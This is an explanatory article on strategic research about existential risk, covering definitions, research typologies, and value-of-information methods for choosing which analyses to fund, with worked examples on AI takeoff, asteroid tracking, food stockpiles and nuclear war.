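# Strategic research for decisions about existential risk: which analyses to do and how to choose among them

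## What strategic research on existential risk is

Strategic research on existential risk is the study of how best to lower the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its prospects. For example, an analyst might ask whether the next ten million dollars should go to reducing the risk from AI, pandemics or nuclear war. Strategic research differs from direct work, which acts on the danger itself, such as designing a safer AI system or campaigning for tighter rules on dangerous pathogens. Its products include forecasts, technology roadmaps, models of how a catastrophe might unfold and comparisons between dangers.

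### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined it as a risk that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. A world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom called such disasters "endurable", but added that this does not make them acceptable.

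The definition has to specify premature extinction because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will go extinct at some point whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe. Extinction is also only one kind of existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists three others: humanity survives but stagnates permanently, perhaps after a collapse from which it never recovers; it reaches a very advanced state of technology, but in a bad form that can't be remedied; or it reaches that state in a good form and then ruins its prospects.

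Global catastrophic risk is a wider category than existential risk. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) describes the term as commonly meaning the risk that a significant fraction of all people die or that well-being falls significantly across the world. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if civilisation never recovered.

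Bostrom justifies drawing the line there with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, since only the second prevents all the history that might have followed.

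Researchers usually compare options of this kind by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose two programmes cost the same (all the numbers here are invented). The first is certain to save 500 lives. The second has 3 chances in 100,000 of preventing a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, and 1 chance in 100,000 of causing such a catastrophe when none would otherwise have happened. The second programme will almost certainly have no effect, but its expected value is 3,000 lives minus 1,000 lives, or 2,000, which is four times that of the first.

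Counting future generations makes the expected value of reducing existential risk enormous. Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which allows for about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. This assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it, and Bostrom acknowledges that he chose the simplest case. Someone who rejects those assumptions still has reason to fear extinction for the sake of everyone now alive, but will not get numbers that large.

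The probabilities are harder to estimate. Humanity has survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so Bostrom infers that natural dangers are unlikely to wipe it out in the next hundred. New technologies have no such record. In 2013 he reported that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, but he conceded that such estimates depend heavily on subjective judgement.

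### Muehlhauser's three kinds of work

In 2012 a handful of organisations were trying to decide what to do about one of these dangers, advanced AI. Luke Muehlhauser then ran one of them, the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His guide *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* (2012) sorts the possible activities into three kinds:

- **Meta-work** builds up resources: money, skills, a community. It is useful whichever plan turns out to be right.
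- **Strategy work** buys a better understanding of the problem. Usually this means getting "smart and self-critical people" to assess the situation, build models and predict what different interventions would do.
- **Direct work** attacks the problem, through technical research, political action or the development of particular technologies.

Muehlhauser admitted that the lines between these kinds of work are fuzzy. A group might raise awareness to collect money, spend it on strategy work, and learn from that work that a particular kind of awareness-raising is the best political action available. Technical research can also produce strategic insight. One commenter on the guide expected work on the mathematics of safe AI to do this, because attempting it shows how hard the problem is. Another replied that this would teach researchers about their own path to advanced AI but little about the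 many others.

Muehlhauser was considering large strategy questions, such as whether AI with general human-level ability is safer if it arrives sooner or later, whether the takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI) will be abrupt or gradual, and how to make an arms race less likely. He complained that little had been written to analyze these questions, apart from vague pieces in private vocabularies, scattered across blogs and mailing lists where busy researchers would never find them. He therefore recommended, among other work, collecting and clarifying what people had already worked out.

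### The June 2012 list

That June Muehlhauser also gave examples of finished and unfinished strategic research. They appeared in a series for donors to the Singularity Institute, *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*, in which each post set out a concrete proposal with an estimate of its cost. After opening with a study of nuclear reactor safety that predated the Three Mile Island accident, he named five pieces of work:

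- a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed software copy of a particular brain
- a book on machine intelligence that Bostrom was then writing, and which came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence*
- *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume from 2008 that Bostrom co-edited
- a computer model of AI risk
- a study of scientists who had given up research they considered dangerous

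He named three more projects that were waiting for funds.

These works use different methods. A roadmap is a kind of engineering forecast, Bostrom's book is mostly philosophical argument, and the study of scientists is history. None of them makes anyone safer by itself. They belong together only because reading them might change how someone spends money or time on existential risk.

Muehlhauser argued for funding strategic research on the grounds that, although it is often hard to tell whether an analysis will be useful, the alternative is to act blindly. He was raising money for an institute that did this research, so his claim deserves extra scrutiny. It is hard to dispute, but it gives funders little guidance, because few of them are choosing between analysis and no analysis. They have to decide which analyses to fund and when to stop.

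### Values, strategy and tactics

In 2019, Convergence Analysis, a group founded to do strategy research on existential risk, proposed a finer division. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson defined strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal" and argued that it deserved priority in their field. They placed it between two other levels of research and added two supporting classes. The questions below follow their examples.

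| Kind of research | What it asks | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Values | What should we value? | Should the overall goal be to minimise existential risk, or to minimise the suffering of farm animals? |
| Strategy | Given the goal, how can we best achieve it? | How should funders divide resources among existential risks, given how large and how near each one is? |
| Tactics | Given the plan, how should we execute it? | How can we foster trust between the US and Chinese governments on AI development? |
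| Informing (support) | What is the world like? | How large is each risk, and when might it strike? |
| Improvement (support) | How can we do the research better? | What role should intuitions play in the methods of moral philosophy? |

Each of the first three levels informs the one below it, and the lowest level is implementation. A group that skips the strategy level still follows some strategy, but one it hasn't examined. Rozendal and colleagues give the example of a person whose working rule is to try to persuade influential people of anything that seems important. They argue that such rules are often wrong in a new field, because nobody has thought about them for long or tested them against results.

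Informing research also depends on strategy. News of a better method of writing genes is much more useful to someone who knows which risks it would raise or lower than to someone with no view of which developments matter. Critics in the comments on the 2019 post thought that its tidy sequence from values to action understated how much the later stages must inform the earlier ones. The replies largely agreed that the process is iterative and that strategy research is not much use without data from the later stages.

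The two schemes only partly overlap. Muehlhauser counts technical safety research as direct work because it works on the problem itself. The later Convergence scheme has no separate level for his meta-work, and treats building research capacity as one form of implementation. For someone deciding what to fund, the Convergence scheme has the practical advantage of separating "how likely is a pandemic?" from "should we spend more on pandemics?", since a good answer to the first may not settle the second.

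In a follow-up post, Convergence Analysis divided strategy research into four tasks. Researchers first map the space by listing possible interventions and their possible consequences. They then construct strategies by combining interventions and putting them in order. For example, funding doctorates in biosecurity, recruiting senior scientists to the subject and introducing experts to policymakers may achieve more together than separately, and the order matters. Next, researchers model the effects of each strategy, and finally they choose between strategies. One contributor to the post personally suspected that modelling was the hardest task, but that mapping was harder than it looks because researchers can easily map part of the space and assume they have covered all of it.

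### Bostrom's argument from unknown signs

The best-known argument for strategic research is in the last chapter of *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom treats a discovery as making information available earlier than it otherwise would have been. Having the answer earlier hardly matters for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, but it may matter a great deal for questions about AI safety. Among the urgent tasks, he prefers those that look good across many scenarios and moral views and that yield a lot for each unit of extra effort. He thinks strategic analysis meets both criteria, as does building up a body of capable people who can respond to its findings.

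He then makes the stronger claim that analysis is especially needed when, for many key factors, "we are radically uncertain even about their sign". The sign of a factor is whether we should want more of it or less. In the invented example above, suppose the second programme's chance of preventing the catastrophe is 2 in 100,000 rather than 3. Its expected value halves to 1,000 lives, but it still beats the alternative. Suppose instead that we had swapped its chances of preventing and causing the catastrophe. The programme then loses 2,000 lives in expectation, and expanding it would probably make things worse. Research that corrects an error about the sign is worth far more than research that makes an estimate more precise.

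In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) calls an idea that exposes such an error a "crucial consideration". He compares it to a hiker carefully working out how much water to carry and exactly which way to walk, then noticing that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which undermines all of that reasoning at once.

Disputes over whether an action raises or lowers risk are easy to find. Muehlhauser's guide records that participants in a 2011 workshop thought faster progress in whole brain emulation would probably increase the risk from AI, whereas the neuroscientist Randal Koene argued in 2012 that emulation was safer than trying to build safe AI from scratch. In 2014, Bostrom tentatively opposed extra funding for emulation and said that his research group held many different views on it. It is also unclear whether warning AI researchers about the danger would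 reduce it. A commenter on Muehlhauser's guide pointed out that the warning contains two claims, that advanced AI would be dangerous and that it would be very powerful, and that researchers inclined to optimism might believe only the second and work harder.

The same reasoning can also count against analysis. In his talk, Bostrom considers whether to fund nanotechnology and finds that the answer keeps reversing. The technology promises great benefits, which is a reason to fund it, but it could also produce terrible weapons, which is a reason not to. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will build it, so funding seems right after all. But the responsible people are already ahead, so extra money would only shorten the time to prepare. He continues for several more steps and sees no clear reason to think that the last one he reached is the end. If another month of thought may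 reverse the conclusion again, it is not obvious that the month was worthwhile. He advises avoiding irreversible acts, changing one's estimates by less than each new argument seems to warrant, and continuing to look for missing considerations.

Bostrom's argument shows how much discovering a crucial consideration would be worth, but not how often a given sum of money will produce such a discovery. One commenter on the 2019 Convergence post thought that many crucial considerations remained undiscovered but that this style of research had nearly exhausted the ones it could reliably reach, and he invited the authors to prove him wrong within a few years.

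### Who does this work now

Several institutes that shaped the field were founded in the 2000s and 2010s, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024. By 2026, larger organisations were also working in the field. The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, has published an assessment of global catastrophic risks over the coming decades (2024) and a study of whether AI could cause human extinction (2025). A seminar at RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence discussed *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build AI with general human-level ability.

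Some groups specialize in forecasting, such as the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a long tournament on existential risks and published the results in 2023. Governments compare risks in official lists such as the UK's National Risk Register, while academics often poll experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, is a Delphi study of 272 experts, a method in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of the group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* brings together existing research for governments, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) is part of a newer line of work on what states should have ready before an AI emergency.

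The literature has grown with the institutions. Jehn and colleagues found about 10 documents from 2010 that used the terms "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and more than 150 from 2023. Some mention the terms only in passing, and much of the rest is what Convergence calls informing research, such as climate modelling or work on food supply after a disaster. Among specific dangers, AI accounts for the most documents, closely followed by climate change. Scholars have studied nuclear war for about as long as climate change, but it does not form its own cluster, perhaps because many of them never use either term.

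## Estimating what an answer is worth before paying for it

Decision analysts value an answer by comparing the choice someone would make today with the choice they would make after learning it. The expected improvement is the most the answer can be worth. The method is well established in health economics, where researchers use it to decide which studies to fund. A recent example is *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026).

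### Setting up the decision

Suppose a funder has $20 million to spend on reducing existential risk from AI and must choose between two programmes, A and B. The numbers in this example are invented. Each programme's effect depends on whether takeoff is fast or slow, and the funder doesn't know which it will be. The table gives the percentage points by which each programme would cut the risk.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
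|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Programme B | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The funder also needs a probability for each state of the world. Say there is a 40% chance of a fast takeoff and a 60% chance of a slow one. Then the expected payoffs are:

- A: (0.4 × 0.10) + (0.6 × 0.02) = 0.052 points
- B: (0.4 × 0.03) + (0.6 × 0.06) = 0.048 points

Without research, the funder should choose A. Estimating what a study would add requires knowing this default choice.

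These payoffs are generous. In the online discussion *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021), one participant was comfortable paying about $100 million for each 0.01 points of existential risk removed. Programme A removes the same amount for under $4 million. The results below are shares of the budget, which would stay the same if all four payoffs were divided by 25.

### What a certain answer is worth

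Now suppose someone could tell the funder for certain how takeoff will go. If it will be fast, the funder picks A and gets 0.10 points. If it will be slow, the funder picks B and gets 0.06. Nobody knows in advance which answer is right, so we weight the two results by their probabilities, which gives (0.4 × 0.10) + (0.6 × 0.06) = 0.076 points.

The expected value of perfect information is the difference between this figure and the 0.052 that the funder can expect anyway, which comes to 0.024 points. In general:

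EVPI = E[max<sub>a</sub> U(a, θ)] − max<sub>a</sub> E[U(a, θ)]

Here *a* is the option, θ is the unknown, U is the payoff and E is the average over the possible values of θ. The two terms differ only in whether the funder chooses an option after learning θ (the left-hand term) or before (the right-hand term).

A quicker calculation gives the same number. The funder was going to choose A, so learning that takeoff will be fast changes nothing. If the funder learns that it will be slow, they switch to B, which gains 0.04 points. The chance of this is 60%, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 points.

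*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to air pollution. In its example, a decision-maker will adopt a policy only if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year. The current estimate is 375, with a plausible range of about 120 to 800, so the decision-maker rejects the policy. Learning that the true number is 300 would be worth nothing, because the decision-maker would still reject the policy, but learning that it is 700 would be worth 200 strokes a year, the excess over the threshold. The expected value of perfect information is the average of such gains over every value the true number might take.

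To turn 0.024 points into a price, we have to remember that the cost of the research comes out of the same $20 million. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two measures that are easy to confuse: the expected gain from information and its "buying price", *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* being concerned with how they behave when the decision-maker cares about risk. The buying price is the most one should pay. If returns are linear, so that half the money does half the good, a funder who spends a share *f* of the budget on a certain answer keeps (1 − *f*) × 0.076 points. The price is right at the limit when this equals 0.052:

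*f* = 1 − (0.052 ÷ 0.076) = 0.32

A certain answer is therefore worth up to 32% of the budget, or about $6.3 million, and no study of takeoff speed could be worth more than that to this funder.

Linear returns are a strong assumption. If the good each programme does instead grows with the square root of its funding, so that a quarter of the money does half the good, the funder would do best to split the budget as a hedge against being wrong. An answer that was certain to be right would then be worth about 21% of the budget.

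Because real decisions have several unknowns, analysts calculate the expected value of *partial* perfect information, which is the value of learning one unknown for certain while the others stay uncertain. A funder can then compare the value of answering different questions. Jackson and colleagues warn that the more common practice of varying one input at a time and watching the output can miss an input that would be valuable to learn.

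### What a fallible study is worth

No study of takeoff will be certain. Suppose one is right 70% of the time, whichever way takeoff will in fact go. The funder chooses A if the study points to a fast takeoff and B if it points to a slow one. The expected payoff is then:

- if takeoff will be fast: (0.7 × 0.10) + (0.3 × 0.03) = 0.079
- if takeoff will be slow: (0.7 × 0.06) + (0.3 × 0.02) = 0.048
- overall: (0.4 × 0.079) + (0.6 × 0.048) = 0.0604

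That is 0.0084 points better than choosing A without research. By the same formula, the study is worth up to 1 − (0.052 ÷ 0.0604), or 14% of the budget, about $2.8 million. Cutting the accuracy from 100% to 70% removes more than half of the value, because the money now sometimes goes to the wrong programme.

The general formula for an imperfect study replaces knowledge of θ with knowledge of the study's result, *z*:

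Value of the study = E<sub>z</sub>[max<sub>a</sub> E[U(a, θ) | z]] − max<sub>a</sub> E[U(a, θ)]

For each result the study might return, the funder updates the probabilities and picks the best option, then averages the value of those choices over the possible results. Here the study will point to a slow takeoff 54% of the time. That result lowers the chance of a fast takeoff from 40% to 22%, which makes B (0.053) better than A (0.038). Health economists call the expected gain from the study the expected value of sample information. They subtract the study's cost from it and use the remainder to compare designs and sample sizes.

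The formula assumes that the funder acts on the result. If the funder will do so only half the time, perhaps because the board has already promised money to A, the expected payoff is halfway between 0.0604 and 0.052, or 0.0562. The study is then worth about 7% of the budget, or $1.5 million. A funder may raise a study's value more cheaply by making sure the board will listen than by improving the study's accuracy. All these figures leave out losses from delay, which can be large.

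### Studies that are worth nothing

The payoffs of A and B are equal when the chance of a fast takeoff is about 36%. The funder should choose A if the chance is higher and B if it is lower. A study has value in this example only if at least one possible result would move the funder's estimate from one side of 36% to the other.

A study that is right 52% of the time provides some evidence but is worth nothing to this funder. If it points to a slow takeoff, the chance of a fast one falls from 40% to 38%, and the funder still chooses A. A funder who followed the study would have an expected payoff of 0.051, which is lower than if they had ignored it. A study has to be right about 54% of the time before this funder should pay anything for it.

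An accurate study can be worthless too. Suppose the funder had started out 80% confident of a fast takeoff. The study with 70% accuracy could lower that confidence no further than 63%, and A would remain the better choice. Answering any question, however important it sounds, is worthless if one option is better whatever the answer.

Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), discusses a real choice of this kind in *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*. Nuclear power reduces the risk from climate change but may increase the risk of nuclear war by helping weapons to spread. To decide whether a plant reduces total risk, we would need to estimate both effects. But energy conservation and renewable power reduce climate risk without increasing the risk of war. Baum argues that if they are clearly preferable on other grounds as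 well, we don't need to estimate either effect.

A search for asteroids shows how the value of an answer depends on what people can do with it. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021) estimates what humanity gained from roughly $600 million of searching. Before the search, the historical record suggested a 1 in 5,000 chance per century that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide would hit Earth. Newberry assumes that such an impact would kill 1.9 billion people and that early warning would give a 1 in 20 chance of preventing those deaths, though the 1 in 20 is a placeholder. On these assumptions, the search was worth 19,000 lives in expectation (1.9 billion ÷ 5,000 ÷ 20), at about $31,600 each. If there were no way to deflect an asteroid or prepare for it, this calculation would give the search no value.

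The search found nothing on course to hit us, and the estimated risk fell to about 1 in 120,000. That still means about 16,000 expected deaths, and Newberry calculates that another $1.2 billion of work could remove nearly all of them at $75,000 per life. But this time he leaves out the 1 in 20 factor. A better survey can reduce the *estimate* of the risk to almost zero, but it saves lives only if it finds an asteroid that we can then do something about. Including the factor gives about $1.5 million per life. Newberry warns that the draft probably contains errors, and this one is easy to make.

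### Barrett's method: no price on lives

The $20 million example had a fixed budget. Without one, we also have to decide how much society should pay to learn more about a global catastrophe. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would convert lives into dollars, using a figure called the value of a statistical life.

The Darden School of Business' *Evaluating investments in asteroid detection* describes such an estimate, in which Asa Palley and his co-authors used a decision tree with more than 200 branches to judge whether two telescopes, at $700 million and $800 million, were worth their cost. The value placed on a life affected the result more than any other input. The ground-based telescope was worthwhile if a life was worth more than $1.18 million, and adding the space telescope was worthwhile above $3 million. Published values range from $45,000 to $18.3 million, and a US road safety agency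 uses about $14.2 million, so most American analysts would approve both telescopes.

Anthony Barrett, who founded GCRI with Baum, rejects this approach for global catastrophes in *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017). He notes that published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. He also doubts that a price derived from small risks to individuals still makes sense when civilisation is at stake, and says the indirect effects of a catastrophe are very hard to price. He therefore measures only cost-effectiveness, meaning the reduction in the yearly probability of global catastrophe per dollar spent.

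For this he treats catastrophe as all or nothing, with every event that crosses the threshold equally bad. The size of the loss is then the same on both sides of any comparison and cancels out.

The derivation in his appendix starts from a funder who always buys the most cost-effective option. Write *r* for the reduction in risk from the best option and *c* for its cost, with *b* for "before research" and *a* for "after research". Research is worth buying up to the price *w* at which it leaves the funder no better off than before:

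r<sub>b</sub> ÷ c<sub>b</sub> = r<sub>a</sub> ÷ (c<sub>a</sub> + w)

Rearranging gives w = c<sub>b</sub> × (r<sub>a</sub> ÷ r<sub>b</sub>) − c<sub>a</sub>. The risks and costs are uncertain, so Barrett takes the average over all their possible values:

Value of information = E[c<sub>b</sub> × (r<sub>a</sub> ÷ r<sub>b</sub>) − c<sub>a</sub>]

The equation before averaging agrees with the earlier method. In the $20 million example, the expected reduction is 0.052 points before research and 0.076 after it, and either programme costs $20 million, so *w* is 20 × (0.076 ÷ 0.052) − 20, or about $9.2 million. This is more than the $6.3 million we found before because Barrett's funder pays for research on top of the programme. Both amounts are 32% of total spending, which is $29.2 million for Barrett's funder and $20 million in the earlier method.

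### Asteroids, comets and nuclear war

Barrett illustrates the formula with three dangers: asteroids that telescopes can detect, dark comets that may not be detected until too late, and nuclear war. Each has an uncertain yearly probability of causing a global catastrophe. He calls the model "notional" and did not use the latest astronomical data.

He compares two ways of reducing the risk. A programme to track and redirect asteroids would cost $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion, and would remove between 10% and 90% of the risk from visible asteroids but none of the risk from the other two dangers. A one-year stockpile of food for 7 billion people, at 70 cents per person per day, would cost about $1.8 trillion. It would remove between 10% and 90% of the risk from each of the three dangers, because all three could ruin harvests.

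We can check his average results by hand. The ranges for the yearly probabilities have these averages:

- Visible asteroids: an uncertainty factor averaging 1.17, times the 15% of asteroids still undiscovered, times one impact per 300,000 years, gives 5.8 × 10<sup>−7</sup>.
- Dark comets: the same factor, times a multiplier averaging 2, times one impact per 300,000 years, gives 7.8 × 10<sup>−6</sup>.
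- Nuclear war: a triangular distribution from 0 to 0.001 that peaks at 0.0001 has an average of 3.7 × 10<sup>−4</sup>.

Both measures remove half of the risks they affect, on average. Dividing the reduction by the cost gives the following.

| Measure | Yearly risk removed | Cost | Reduction per dollar | Barrett's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid tracking | 2.9 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | $7.5 billion | 3.9 × 10<sup>−17</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>−17</sup> |
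| Food, with nuclear war in scope | 1.9 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | $1.8 trillion | 1.0 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| Food, without nuclear war | 4.2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | $1.8 trillion | 2.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−18</sup> |

His figures hold up. Food stockpiles are almost three times as cost-effective as tracking if nuclear war is in scope, but tracking is about 17 times as cost-effective as food stockpiles if it isn't. An asteroid specialist and someone responsible for all catastrophes could therefore agree on every number and still recommend different programmes.

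More recent estimates do not change this. Newberry, drawing on Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), puts the remaining risk from asteroids at about 1 in 120,000 per century and the risk from comets at about the same, both far below Barrett's averages. With those numbers, food leads by a factor of about 18 if nuclear war counts, and tracking leads by a factor of 120 if it doesn't.

Barrett then ran 10,000 random draws from the ranges to see how often the option that was best on average would be the wrong choice. Food was the more cost-effective measure in 80% of draws when nuclear war was included, while tracking was more cost-effective in 99.9% when it was excluded. He calculated that perfect information would be worth $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it. He takes this as evidence that such research could be very valuable, and more so when it covers several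 dangers at once.

The $400 million figure is suspect. If tracking is more cost-effective in 99.9% of draws, then food is more cost-effective in only about ten of the 10,000. Draws that leave the choice unchanged should add nothing, so those ten account for the entire value, at roughly $400 billion each. They contribute so much because the stockpile is so expensive. If food is 20% more cost-effective than tracking in a particular draw, the formula counts 20% of $1.8 trillion as money the funder could have spent on research. But the funder has to pay for the research before finding out which draw matches reality.

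The rule Barrett started from, which compares average cost-effectiveness before and after research, gives a much smaller figure. Even with the most favourable inputs, food without nuclear war removes at most 1.4 × 10<sup>−17</sup> of risk per dollar. It is the best option in one draw in a thousand, so perfect information adds less than 1.4 × 10<sup>−20</sup> to the average. That is under 0.04% of what tracking already achieves. A funder about to spend $7.5 billion on tracking should therefore pay at most 0.04% of that, or about $3 million, for the information.

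The $2 billion figure comes from the same formula, but it is at least based on about 2,000 draws in which the choice changes. The paper's comparison of the two programmes is sounder, because it depends only on averages that anyone can check.

### Can research pay if the best option stays the same?

Barrett writes that research can have positive expected value even if it doesn't change which option is best, as long as it is cheap and reduces uncertainty enough. This seems to contradict the $20 million example. Jackson and colleagues state the standard view that information has value only if it changes the decision.

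The disagreement comes from a step in Barrett's appendix. He begins with a ratio of averages (the average reduction after research, divided by the average reduction before) and ends with an average of ratios. He justifies the step by assuming that risks and costs are uncorrelated, but even then the average of a ratio usually differs from the ratio of the averages.

Suppose, for example, that a programme will remove either 1 or 3 units of risk, with equal probability. We expect it to remove 2 units before the research and, on average, 2 units after it, because good and bad news are equally likely. The ratio of these averages is 1, so by Barrett's formula the research is worth nothing. If we instead draw the "before" and "after" figures separately and average their ratios, the four possible ratios are 1, 3, one third and 1, and their average is 1.33. The research now appears to be worth a third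 of the programme's cost, even though it has not changed what anyone does.

The claim is still partly right if we read "option" narrowly. Research that leaves A ahead of B may show that A should get $40 million rather than $20 million, that it should start next year or in a different country, or that neither programme is worth the money. These findings would change the decision, but a table that lists only A and B leaves them out. Barrett's framework can't capture the finding that neither is worth the money, because doing nothing has a cost-effectiveness of zero and any measure that reduces risk at all will beat it. Before concluding that a study is worthless, a funder should check whether the list of options includes different amounts, dates and designs.

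### Invented probabilities

Every result for the $20 million example depends on the 40% chance of a fast takeoff, which is not based on any data. The table shows how the results change if the funder starts from a different probability and everything else stays the same.

| Chance of fast takeoff | Choice without research | Most that a certain answer is worth | Most that a study with 70% accuracy is worth |
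|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | B | 21% of budget | less than 1% |
| 30% | B | 29% | 11% |
| 40% | A | 32% | 14% |
| 50% | A | 25% | 6% |
| 60% | A | 19% | nothing |
| 80% | A | 9% | nothing |

The value of an answer that is certain to be right changes fairly slowly with the funder's starting probability. The value of the realistic study falls from 14% of the budget at a starting probability of 40% to nothing at 60%, and two sensible people could easily differ by that much about takeoff. The 70% is also made up. A funder who uses the method on a question like this should calculate a similar table and distrust any case for a study that depends on one row of it.

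*When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) proposes a method from economics for valuing further evidence about a policy without starting probabilities. Its measure, the A-value, is the break-even cost of collecting that evidence. The method minimises worst-case regret, where regret is how far a choice falls short of the best one available to someone who knew the truth. It needs only an estimate of the policy's effect and its standard error. Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied it to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout of each programme. The median break-even cost of another study was about $3,500, but the mean was $310,000. If each new study cost $500,000, only three would be worth doing.

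The A-value can't be applied directly to takeoff speed, because it starts from an unbiased measurement of the effect, and nobody has measured a takeoff. But the funder in the $20 million example can use worst-case regret. Putting 64% of the budget into A and the rest into B limits the shortfall to about 0.025 points, whether takeoff is fast or slow. Buying a certain answer with a share *f* of the budget leaves a worst-case shortfall of 0.10 × *f*, which reaches 0.025 when *f* is 25%, so the answer is worth up to about a quarter of the budget. This calculation doesn't require a probability of fast takeoff, but it does rely on payoffs for A and B that are still guesses.

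### Missing options

The method also takes the list of options as given. Decision analysts call this a "small world" assumption, meaning that the model is complete and only the values of some inputs are unknown. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Value of information four examples* objects that in some decisions, such as choosing a career, listing the options is probably harder than picking one.

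Suppose the funder in the example has overlooked a programme C, which would cut the risk by 0.08 points however takeoff goes. Discovering C raises the expected payoff from 0.052 to 0.08, a larger gain than a perfect forecast of takeoff would bring with only A and B to choose from. Once C is an option, the study with 70% accuracy is worth nothing, because C has a higher expected payoff than A or B whatever the study finds. A funder who had carefully calculated the value of forecasting, but only for A and B, would have paid for the study when a search for other programmes would have been more useful.

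Barrett's example has a gap of this kind. He mentions in a note that alternative foods, which people could produce after crops fail, might be more cost-effective than stockpiles, though with greater uncertainty. *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally* models several ways of preparing to use them, including planning and research. A much cheaper way to feed people could change the comparison with tracking, and more information about comets would not have revealed that option.

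### Interacting risks

Barrett assumes that one catastrophe doesn't make another more likely, except where the analyst builds that link into the model, and he admits that nobody could model all the links. Even when two risks are independent, each slightly reduces the value of eliminating the other. If two independent dangers each have a 10% chance of ending civilisation this century, the total risk is 19% rather than 20%, because both might strike. Eliminating one removes 9 percentage points rather than 10, since the other might have ended civilisation anyway. This hardly matters for yearly risks as small as Barrett's, but it matters more for someone who thinks AI poses a large risk over the century.

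The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue that governments should consider all catastrophes together when deciding which to avert. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, cost-benefit analysis typically examines one at a time, weighing a telescope, for instance, only against the asteroids it might find. This approach can wrongly rule out the food stockpile. An agency that judged it only against asteroids and comets would reject it, and so might other agencies that each considered a single danger.

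### Many decision-makers

Barrett's calculation assumes a single well-funded actor who wants to reduce catastrophic risk as cheaply as possible, though he acknowledges that no such actor exists. The real actors are space agencies, foundations, companies and individual researchers, each with a limited budget and other goals, so nobody is in a position to weigh $7.5 billion of asteroid tracking against $1.8 trillion of food.

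An answer that several funders can use can be worth more in total than any one of them would pay. Suppose five funders each have $20 million, share the beliefs in the example and would all act on the result. A conclusive answer is worth up to $6.3 million to each, or about $32 million in total, as long as A and B can use the extra money as effectively. An $8 million study that gave this answer would be well worth funding as a group, but no member would pay for it alone. Health economists make the same adjustment when they multiply the benefit per patient by the number of patients a decision will affect. In practice, some of the five will disagree about the starting probability or ignore the result, so an estimate has to discount for both.

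Estimating the value of research also takes time. Baum notes that formally analysing which analysis to do makes a project more complex, and that GCRI has ultimately had to rely on judgement. He recommends working in stages, starting with a small, simple analysis, because it is often hard to tell how feasible a larger one would be until work has begun. A small grant may justify no more than filling in a table with two options and two states.

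## Finding the questions whose answers would change a decision

We can't calculate what an answer is worth until we have a question. Many people who want to reduce existential risk start with a worry instead, for example that AI systems will take control from humans. To turn a worry into a researchable question, we have to decide what would count as an answer and who would act differently because of it.

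### Published lists

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists 25 strategic questions about AI. Some are about how the world works, such as how abrupt a takeoff would be. Others are really decisions, such as "Which interventions should we prioritize?" Nobody could answer that one without first answering several of the others, but the list doesn't indicate which. The questions are "in no particular order", and Muehlhauser asked readers to pick the three to five that were "low-hanging fruit". That would rank them by how easy they are to answer rather than by how much the answers are worth.

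Later lists are more organised. AI Impacts, a group that researches how advanced AI will develop, published one in 2020 in which broad questions branch into narrower ones. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, makes the question about takeoff measurable by asking how long AI will take to go from automating 15% of the work people did in 2023 to automating 60%. The list rates every question's importance from one to three stars. It also marks which of its most important questions suit forecasting tournaments, which need longer research and which mainly need someone to gather data.

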